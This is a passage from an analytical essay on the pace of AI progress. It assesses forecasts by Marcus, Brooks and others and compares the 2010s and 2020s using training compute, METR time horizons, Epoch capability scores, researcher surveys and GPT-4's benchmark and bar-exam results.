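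Marcus gave the seventh prediction a deadline of about a decade. He expected developers to shift from making language models bigger to combining them with other techniques, including explicit tools for reasoning. HunterJay's reviews partly support this. He found that making models bigger had not been a major source of improvement in 2025, and he regretted not foreseeing "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before they answer. But reasoning models are still large language models that developers have trained further, so someone who disagrees with Marcus could also claim them as a success.

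Some of the predictions were easy to get right, since hardly anyone expected GPT-4 to drive a car. Marcus was probably wrong about how much excitement GPT-4 would cause. Romero, a newsletter writer, came closer by predicting that it would cause less of a sensation than ChatGPT.

A more important limitation is that none of the seven predictions concerned how many people would use GPT-4 or for what. Marcus himself called GPT-4 "a fine tool for brainstorming, and for first drafts", and drafts are easy to check. He could therefore be right about almost all of the model's weaknesses even if it changed how people worked. His argument applies best to medicine and law, where a mistake can do serious harm and the user may not notice it.

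### An old mistake and a slow taxi

Brooks has worked in AI since 1976 and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050. He wanted to correct what he saw as irrational enthusiasm, so most of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. This form favours pessimists, because the prediction is correct even if the event never happens.

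In the scorecard for 1 January 2023, Brooks (2023) told his readers to calm down. He wrote that AI had produced "lots of froth" in 2022 but little new technology that was reliable and in use.

Brooks's main reason was that people confuse performance with competence. Someone who can discuss an X-ray with a colleague can also look out of the window and describe the weather. People learn to make this kind of inference about one another, but they also make it about AI systems, where it fails. A program that writes a good sonnet may be unable to count its lines. Brooks thought users had to keep checking the results because they could not know in advance whether an answer would be brilliant or silly.

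He also thought people had made the same mistake before. Some had expected deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to make radiologists and truck drivers redundant within a few years. By 2023 both occupations were short of workers, although deep learning had given them valuable tools.

Brooks had learned from self-driving cars how long it takes to turn a working system into a service. In 2022 he took three rides in San Francisco in driverless cars run by the company Cruise. The cars reached their destinations, but they avoided traffic and difficult turns, and he reckoned they took twice as long as a human driver would. One car picked him up beside construction work, so he had to walk into the road to get in. Cruise had about 32 cars in the service, ran them only at night in good weather, and was losing $5 million a day.

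A reader replied that Brooks had underestimated ChatGPT. The reader had tried to stump it with common-sense puzzles, such as how to get a ring out of a storm drain with some string and a few sheets of paper held by a paper clip, and ChatGPT solved more of them than expected.

Brooks added a new, undated prediction that large language models "may find a niche". He expected the novelty to wear off as people tried to build real systems with them and found it hard to deliver what others had promised. A year later, Brooks (2024) described ChatGPT and similar programs as the "indisputable next big thing" in AI. That description is hard to reconcile with a niche, and OpenAI's revenue is another reason to count the prediction as wrong. But he was right that it would be hard to build dependable products. In January 2026 he still thought companies needed to surround language models with other mechanisms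 to control their mistakes.

The phrase "next big thing" came from Brooks's 2018 prediction that a generally agreed successor to deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) counted this as a success because large language models had arrived in 2023. But Brooks had guessed a year earlier that the successor might be "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and he later admitted that he had been lucky with the date.

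Even that grade is generous, because large language models are deep neural networks and therefore a product of deep learning rather than its successor. Brooks had discounted other candidates for the same reason in January 2022.

One of his predictions was too optimistic. He had expected that by 2025 people could use a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations over a long period and did not fall into obvious patterns. At the start of 2024 he judged that half of this had come true, because ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation without becoming repetitive but had no lasting memory. Ordinary users in 2023 probably found the improved conversation easier to notice than the lack of memory.

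Brooks also warned in January 2024 that another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapse, might come very soon, as IFLScience reported. Two years later, no winter had come, and he wrote that hype about AI was at its peak and investment was massive.

Brooks's expectation of slow deployment held up best for physical machines. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In mid-2026, he declared this prediction correct, 18 months before its deadline, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). Waymo, the leading company, had served five major cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026.

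A driverless taxi company has to build cars, prepare for each new city and send people out when a car gets stuck, while OpenAI could offer ChatGPT to anyone with a web browser on the first day. Brooks's experience with robots therefore helped him judge driverless taxis well but misled him about how quickly people would take up a chatbot. He has since stressed that people go wrong when they assume research, hype, deployment and economic change all move at the same speed.

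Brooks's later scorecards raise another problem with grading his predictions. He introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for products that look like something he said would take longer, but work differently from what their makers had promised. Waymo's cars, for example, have no driver inside, but when a car needs help, a person elsewhere can look at its camera images and give it instructions. An engineer may reasonably say that the car does not fully drive itself, but for a question about ordinary life, it matters more that the passenger crossed the city with no driver in the car.

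### Two judgments from late 2023

HunterJay published his forecasts on 6 October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 came out. For the rest of the year he expected "small improvements" in language models and image generators and slight ones in video. He called the forecasts mostly intuitive and gave each a roughly 40% to 70% chance of coming true.

Fifteen months later, he graded his eight specific forecasts for the rest of 2023, marking four as true, two as mostly true, one as debatable and one as false. OpenAI and Anthropic had released slightly better versions of their models in November. Google had relaunched its chatbot with a new model, Gemini, in December, although the strongest version did not come out until February. The false forecast was that a new model about as good as GPT-3.5 would be released for anyone to download. In his judgment, none had been.

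He did not take much credit for this, because most of the forecasts had been "very trivial to get right" over only three months. Some were also vague. One reader had pointed out that "competitive to ChatGPT" could refer to the free version or to the paid one, which was much better.

HunterJay's forecast is weak evidence that 2023 was an incremental year. It did not cover the first nine months, when GPT-4 was released, and any technology that advances through occasional large releases will seem to progress in small steps between them. In the same post he predicted that 2024 would bring a model as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3.5, and he put the chance of human-level general AI by 2029 at 50%, so he was not sceptical about AI in general. He later judged the 2024 prediction mostly true.

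In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who soon returned, and rumours spread that a secret project called Q* had achieved an alarming breakthrough. Marcus was sceptical, and pointed out that it would be extraordinary for a company to turn even a real breakthrough into a product within months. The technology journalist Mike Elgan made a broader claim in a Computerworld column, which he summarised on his website as a debunking of "hyperbolic rumors" that also explained "the actual slow pace of change" in AI.

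The rumours rested on anonymous accounts of a system that outsiders could not test, so it was sensible to doubt them. But a false rumour about one project would not show that the whole field was moving slowly. HunterJay's small improvements fit Elgan's description if we look only at the autumn, but the release of GPT-4 in March fits it much less well. Whether the pace was slow also depends on the comparison, and the obvious one is with AI's progress in the 2010s.

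## Was AI progress faster in the 2020s than in the 2010s?

The 2010s set a high standard for any later decade. When the decade began, few researchers worked on neural networks, which had gone out of favour in the 1990s. By 2020, neural networks recognised faces, transcribed speech, translated web pages and had beaten the best human players at the board game Go. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, dates this progress from about 2011 to 2021. Jeff Dean led Google's AI research for part of that time, so he was describing some of his colleagues' work.

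Dean attributes the timing mainly to computing power. As a student in 1990, he wrote a thesis on training a neural network with many processors at once, and he believed that using 64 processors instead of one would make such networks far more useful. They needed about a million times more computing power, which computers began to provide only around 2008. Researchers had also discovered that graphics chips suited the necessary calculations.

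### What the 2010s produced

Image recognition improved first. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that missed the right answer for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. That year Google also presented a very large network trained on unlabelled still frames from YouTube videos. Some of its artificial neurons had learned to respond to human faces or to cats. By 2015, according to Mind Matters' *So Is an AI Winter Really Coming This Time?*, image recognition systems had outperformed people in the ImageNet contest.

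Speech recognition and translation improved next. In October 2016 Microsoft researchers reported a program that got 5.9% of the words wrong in a standard set of recorded phone calls, about as many as professional transcribers. A few weeks earlier, Google had begun to replace its phrase-by-phrase translation software with a neural network that took in the whole sentence. In Google's own test on simple sentences, the new system made about 60% fewer errors. Google could run such networks for the public because it had designed a chip for them. Dean says the chip was 10 to 100 times better than other processors of the time, both in speed and in work done per watt.

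In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, which got much less attention but was the most important invention for the next decade. The transformer is a neural network design that compares all the words in a passage with one another at the same time. Many earlier language networks read one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer can do much more of this work in parallel, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. GPT-3 and the model behind ChatGPT are both transformers, so the best-known AI products of the 2020s use a design from the 2010s.

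Dean reports that scientists posted more than 32 times as many machine-learning papers on the main preprint site in 2018 as in 2009. This count measures research effort, however, and many of those papers may have added little.

The systems of the 2010s were less striking to use than ChatGPT because each did a single job, usually inside a product that people already had. AlphaGo could play Go but not translate text, which required a separate system such as Google's translator.

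By January 2020 some researchers thought AI progress was slowing. BBC News' *Researchers*, an article on whether another "AI winter" was near, quoted Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI in Edinburgh, on "a general feeling of plateau". The roboticist Noel Sharkey liked the term "AI autumn". Marcus thought researchers had realised that existing techniques had limits. Edward Grefenstette, a scientist at Facebook, agreed that more data and computing power had brought impressive advances but did not think this approach would work for every problem. But Neil Lawrence of Cambridge University thought AI was still in its "wonder years".

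Four months later OpenAI published GPT-3, which was essentially a much larger GPT-2. The researchers who felt a plateau in January were well placed to judge, but they misjudged the rest of the year. That is a reason to compare the decades with measurements where possible.

### The growth of training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the only common measure of AI progress with good data for both decades. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiles estimates for 123 important AI systems from 1952 to 2022. It finds that compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every six months after that. It also identifies a separate group of very large systems that began in late 2015 with AlphaGo. These used 10 to 100 times as much compute as ordinary systems, but their compute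 doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

A quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year. In ten years it doubles 20 times and grows about a million-fold, while a quantity that doubles every 20 months doubles only six times and grows 64-fold.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, later extended this work in *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which uses three times as many estimates and runs to May 2024. It found that the training compute of notable models as a whole had continued to grow by about four times a year. The training compute of the largest models, those in the top ten when they came out, grew by 6.9 times a year from 2010 to June 2020 and more slowly after that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, reports growth of five times a year for the largest language models since 2020.

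| Models and period | Estimate by | Growth per year | Growth if it lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important AI systems before 2010 | Sevilla and colleagues | 1.5 times | 64 times |
| Important AI systems, 2010 to 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues | 4 times | About 1 million times |
| Largest models, 2010 to June 2020 | Epoch AI | 6.9 times | About 240 million times |
| Largest language models since 2020 | Epoch AI | 5 times | About 10 million times |

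By this measure, the 2020s have not been faster than the 2010s. The sharp change came around 2010, and the compute of the largest models may have grown more quickly before 2020 than after it. Epoch AI finds strong evidence of a slowdown around 2018 but is less sure of its date and size. One possible explanation is that researchers in the early 2010s used much less computing power than was available to them, so they could increase it quickly, while later growth required building dedicated clusters.

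Estimates of compute growth depend heavily on which systems and dates are chosen. An early OpenAI analysis of 15 systems from 2012 to 2018 found that compute doubled every 3.4 months. Lyzhov compared the largest system of 2017 with the largest of 2020 and found hardly any growth, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used most of its compute to simulate an enormous number of games against itself. Growth therefore looks very steep if the trend ends with AlphaGo Zero and almost flat if it begins there. Sevilla and colleagues avoid some of this problem by using more systems, but they admit that they chose by eye which ones to count as very large models.

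The growth of language models helps to explain why many people felt that AI progress was accelerating. Between June 2017 and May 2024, the compute of notable language models grew about 9.5 times a year, roughly twice as fast as that of AI models in general. Language models started far behind image and game-playing systems and caught up around the middle of 2020, close to the launch of GPT-3. After that, the largest ones grew at about the same rate as the rest of the frontier. Someone who followed only language models would have seen several years of unusually fast growth without seeing that these models were catching up with other kinds.

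The largest models of 2023 took about as much computation to train as the longer trend would have predicted in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020. If that number had grown fourfold each year, the largest model in March 2023 would have used 1 × 10²⁵ operations, and with fivefold growth it would have used 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out that month, is 2 × 10²⁵. Its estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, which followed in December, also lies between the two projections for that month.

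Equal growth rates in training compute can still lead to very different products. A millionfold increase that starts with a network for sorting small pictures ends with something like GPT-3, and the next increase starts from there. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took less than three years and added about 65 times as many operations as GPT-3 had used in total. Someone who judges by what AI can do may reasonably find the 2020s more dramatic, although compute grew no faster than before.

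Compute is also only an input. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to larger scale, so better methods and other factors must account for the rest. It also finds that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending, and a smaller part from better hardware. None of these figures shows how much more useful a model becomes when a company spends five times as much on training it.

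### Time horizons and test scores

Giving AI systems from both decades the same test would be the ideal way to find out whether they improved faster in the 2020s. No such test exists, but two measures can be used to compare models within the 2020s.

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. Its staff record how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have models attempt the same tasks. They use the results to estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

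| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives all these values except the one for GPT-2, which comes from an earlier version of the measurements. METR lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% in March 2026. The estimates were already rough before that correction, and the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 could have been anywhere from about 3 to 12 hours.

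The horizon grew roughly ninetyfold in the about 40 months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and by about the same factor in the 32 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR's trend lines show a larger speedup. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17.

Part of the difference comes from a change in the tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Both changes made the trend line steeper. But the old tasks had also shown faster growth since 2024, with a doubling every 109 days, so the revision did not create the acceleration. A greater weakness is that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had to estimate how long the others would take.

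The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks. A benchmark that is hard for one generation of models is often too easy for the next, so few can be used for long. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes a way to combine them. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if enough other models were tested on both, because the overlapping results indicate which benchmark is harder. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

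Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the best score reached at each date between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after it. Two lines fitted clearly better than one, although only 17 models set a new record during those four years. To test how much the result depended on a few of them, the paper repeats the calculation on many random selections of the data. The middle 90% of the estimates ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the turning point, and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up.

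A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared four measures and found a speed-up in three: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary language models and reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the turning point in the earlier analysis. The two dates may not conflict, because the earlier analysis fitted two lines that had to meet. Such lines cannot show a sudden jump, so the best fit may start the steeper line too early to compensate.

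The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can therefore train models on such problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training procedure rewards the correct ones. Progress may have been slower on tasks such as writing a tactful letter or planning a family holiday, which are closer to what most people would ask for.

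It is unclear how long the faster pace will last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. At Anthropic, at least, progress seems to have sped up instead. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

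Outsiders can't check that conclusion properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details could help others go faster. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

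Neither measure can show whether AI progress was faster in the 2020s than in the 2010s. METR's begins with GPT-2 in 2019, and the best-known AI programs of the 2010s could not attempt its tasks. An image classifier would have scored zero on a programming problem in both 2012 and 2015, however much it had improved at classifying images. The ECI has a similar problem because AlphaGo and Google's translator have no scores on the tests used for language models. Epoch AI could not extend its data back even to 2020 without a gap, because only two models from 2019 and 2020 had enough scores. These measures can show that progress sped up within the 2020s, but progress in the 2010s could have been faster or slower than it was before or after that change.

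### What researchers expected

Another approach is to ask whether AI surprised experts. In 2016 Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. She asked, among other things, when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. In the summer of 2022 she put the same questions to a new sample. About 740 researchers (17%) replied, 45 of whom had also taken part in 2016.

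In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared both sets of forecasts with what had happened by 2023. The table lists some of the 32 milestones, with researchers' median estimate of the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each one.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
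| Write a simple program, such as one that sorts a list | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 forecasts looked very good. By Alexander's count, the researchers had placed six milestones too early and six too late, so they showed no overall lean towards optimism or pessimism. Only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside the ranges they had given. Taken alone, the 2016 survey would suggest that AI advanced between 2016 and 2022 at about the pace specialists expected.

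The 2022 survey undermined that conclusion. AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than the second group predicted and none later, and for eight of the nine the researchers had thought such an early date very unlikely. AI had already done some of these tasks before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 still expected this to take until 2027. The respondents may have assumed that a question about a task AI had already done must mean something harder. That does not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

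Alexander suspects that the researchers' forecasts mostly reflected how hard a task sounded. A task of medium difficulty seemed five to ten years away in 2016, which happened to be right, and a similar task seemed equally far away in 2022. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, about halfway between staying the same and moving the full six years. The order in which the researchers expected AI to solve the tasks also had almost no relation to the actual order.

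Researchers gave similar waiting times in both surveys, and the tasks arrived roughly on time after 2016 but much earlier than predicted after 2022. That pattern could result from steady progress as well as from a speed-up, because Grace used the same list of tasks both times. By 2022 developers had been working on those tasks for six more years, so many were already close to completion. The researchers' mistake was not shortening their estimates to account for this.

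AI progress also surprised people in the 2010s. Brendan Dixon, who wrote the Mind Matters article, thought AI had passed several milestones that decade many years earlier than expected, including AlphaGo's victory. Surprise depends partly on what people expected, and nobody ran a comparable survey in 2010.

The surveys are more useful as a record of when researchers changed their minds. Grace also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they could do the same for every occupation. She meant these as two versions of the same question, but the answers differed by many decades. She repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with a much larger sample from six conferences and journals.

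| Survey | Respondents | Machines better at every task | Machines better at every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the last two columns is a good reason not to take any single date seriously. The changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stayed the same. The first date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years by 2023. Over the same periods, the second moved later by 26 years and then earlier by 48. The most likely reason for the 2023 changes is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, although the broader sample may also have contributed.

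### Before or after the change of pace?

Whether AI advanced faster in the 2020s depends on the measure. Companies increased training compute at no higher a percentage rate than in the 2010s, but the amount they added each year was far larger, as was the range of things a single program could do. Performance on tests, at least in programming and mathematics, rose faster later in the 2020s than earlier in the decade, but there is no good evidence on how either period compares with the 2010s.

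On that last measure, the pace most likely changed after 2023. Epoch AI's best estimate for the turning point is April 2024, and the reasoning models that probably caused it came out even later. METR's figures are consistent with this, since GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November version. The range for the turning point starts three days after GPT-4's release, so the data don't rule out a change in 2023. But that would put the change toward the early end of the range, and something other than reasoning models would have to have caused it.

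Companies were buying equipment for future models, and specialists were taking those models more seriously, before test scores began to rise any faster. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Researchers also brought forward their forecasts of human-level machines in 2023.

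In December 2022, a forecaster could not have used the growth of training compute to show that AI progress had sped up in the 2020s. The safest guess was that the technology would continue on its existing trend in 2023. Training compute was already multiplying by four or five each year, which left plenty of room for models to improve.

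## How much did AI systems improve during 2023?

AI systems made one large advance in 2023, near the start of the year. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and at the end of the year the public still had no clearly better model. However, much of the technical work was done in 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, three months before it released ChatGPT. Some people also used GPT-4 before March without knowing it, because Microsoft had been using it in the new version of Bing since February, as Willison recalled in December.

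After March, most of the progress was in models less capable than GPT-4. Rival companies and makers of free, downloadable models caught up with GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, but not with GPT-4.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tests

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two models on seven benchmarks and on 34 exams or parts of exams. These are some of the results:

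| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics problems) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs in Python) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode, medium level (programming puzzles) | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| LSAT (law school entrance test) | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
| AP Calculus BC (college-level exam for school pupils) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
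| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GRE Writing (graduate school entrance test) | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The GSM-8K result overstates GPT-4's ability, because OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's practice problems in the training data. For the exams, OpenAI also scored GPT-4 without the questions that had appeared in the training data, and reported the lower of the two scores.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on 26 of the 34 exams, equally well on seven and worse on one, a mathematics contest. On three of the seven ties, both models got the top grade. The other four were on exams that include essays. Exam essays are very different from everyday writing such as emails, but these scores don't show that GPT-4 wrote better than GPT-3.5, and writing was one of the main things people used ChatGPT for.

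In another test, closer to everyday use, OpenAI had both models answer 5,214 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT or its developer service. Human reviewers, who weren't told which model had written which answer, judged which one the user would have wanted. They chose GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time, whereas equally good models would each have won about half the time. OpenAI had excluded very short and very common messages, such as greetings, on which the models probably differed less.

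ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave the public a more convenient way to use an existing ability. Much of its appeal came from the later stage of training, in which people rank the model's answers. GPT-4, released in the same chat window in March 2023, was a more capable model. OpenAI found that the ranking stage made no difference on average to GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice exams. The model had already gained the ability to answer those questions in the first stage of training, by learning to predict text.

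### What the bar exam showed

The most famous result came from the Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many American states must pass to practise. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, around the 10th percentile, and that GPT-4 scored 298, around the 90th. The 90th-percentile estimate was probably much too high.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for its origin and found no source for it in OpenAI's documents. The closest match was a chart of scores from Illinois for the exam held in February. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. Martínez therefore compared the two models with more suitable groups:

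| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, essays only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate | 10th percentile | 90th | Not given |
| All July candidates | 1st | 68th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 2nd | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 0 | 45th to 48th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because the exam's organisers do not publish percentiles. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve around the first-time candidates' average of about 288. GPT-4 scored only ten points above that average. Many candidates score close to it, so a few extra points there can move someone past a large share of them.

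The essay score is also doubtful because the researchers who ran the original test marked the essays themselves, without the official marking scheme or examiner training. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample Maryland answers whose marks are unknown.

The multiple-choice result is much better supported. Martínez repeated that half of the exam 50 times, and GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, almost exactly the original figure. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* gives the human average as 68% and GPT-3.5's earlier score as 50%. GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% right when Martínez simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% when he added detailed instructions and worked examples. An ordinary user typing in a legal question would have been closer to the first case.

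According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject the lower percentile. That dispute is about how GPT-4 compares with people, and it hardly affects the comparison with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's percentile also drops when the comparison group changes, and among first-time candidates GPT-3.5 is at the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. In most states that use the exam, the pass mark was at or near 270. GPT-3.5 scored far below that, and GPT-4 passed unless the essay marks were far too generous.

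### Could anyone have seen GPT-4 coming?

OpenAI had predicted part of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The prediction concerned the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts text, so a lower loss is better. The company trained a series of small models, none with more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and fitted their results to a curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

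L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constants a and b describe how quickly the loss falls as compute grows (b is negative), and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to the model's full training compute to predict its final loss, and the prediction was very close.

A lower loss is not enough to predict which tasks a model will be able to do. OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Another task was to judge whether a bet had been worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

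Stephen McAleese made a similar forecast from outside the company in February 2023, a month before the release. He estimated GPT-4's training compute, worked out the loss a model of that size should reach, and then used the relationship between loss and MMLU scores in earlier models to predict GPT-4's score. GPT-3 had scored 43.9% on MMLU, and the record at the time was 75.2%. He predicted that GPT-4 would score 79.4%, and it scored 86.4%.

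McAleese later reviewed his forecast and called this prediction fairly accurate, since his figure was about 8% below the true one. He had correctly predicted that GPT-4 would be a transformer trained to predict text and that it could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, although OpenAI also offered a version with four times that limit. He had wrongly expected that it would not be able to read images and that it would be released around the middle of the year. His estimate of the training compute was about a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure.

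One reader objected that McAleese should have compared the errors instead. He had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong, but it got only 13.6% wrong, so he had predicted about 50% more mistakes than it made. Another reader gave the example of a forecast of 91% when the result is 99%, which predicts nine mistakes in every hundred answers when there is only one. McAleese replied that a student would get an A for either score. The reader answered that in air travel, the difference between 99% and 99.99999% safety is the difference between dozens of crashes an hour and about one a year.

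The readers had the better argument for anyone who wants to rely on the answers and so cares how often the model is wrong. Their method also makes the step to GPT-4 look bigger. Each model made about half as many mistakes on MMLU as the one before, with the share of wrong answers falling from 56% for GPT-3 to 30% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for GPT-4. Progress seems slower when measured by scores, which rose by 26 percentage points from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and by 16 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

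McAleese's forecast was most useful for predicting the direction of change. He relied mainly on data from 2020 and 2021, and thought he could have made almost the same forecast two years earlier. Someone who followed the research could therefore have expected a model to beat the record, even if the size of the improvement surprised them.

### After March

GPT-4 then kept its lead for almost a year. It scored 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus set the next record, 126.9, on 29 February 2024. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no later model has led the index for as long.

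The scores for 2023 come from Epoch AI, which also gives a range of uncertainty for each:

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Meta | February 2023 | 109.4 | 105.8 to 111.7 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.8 | 121.4 to 133.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June version | OpenAI | June 2023 | 112.6 | 108.2 to 120.9 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 119.4 | 115.7 to 125.4 |
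| Llama 2-70B | Meta | July 2023 | 113.2 | 109.6 to 116.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | September 2023 | 111.5 | 108.3 to 114.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | December 2023 | 117.8 | 114.4 to 120.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | December 2023 | 116.7 | 113.9 to 121.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.9 | 124.5 to 131.9 |

The ranges are wide, so small differences, such as Claude 3 Opus's one-point lead over GPT-4, mean little. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored 121.7, four points below the March version, and Anthropic's cheaper model, Claude Instant, scored slightly higher than Claude 2.

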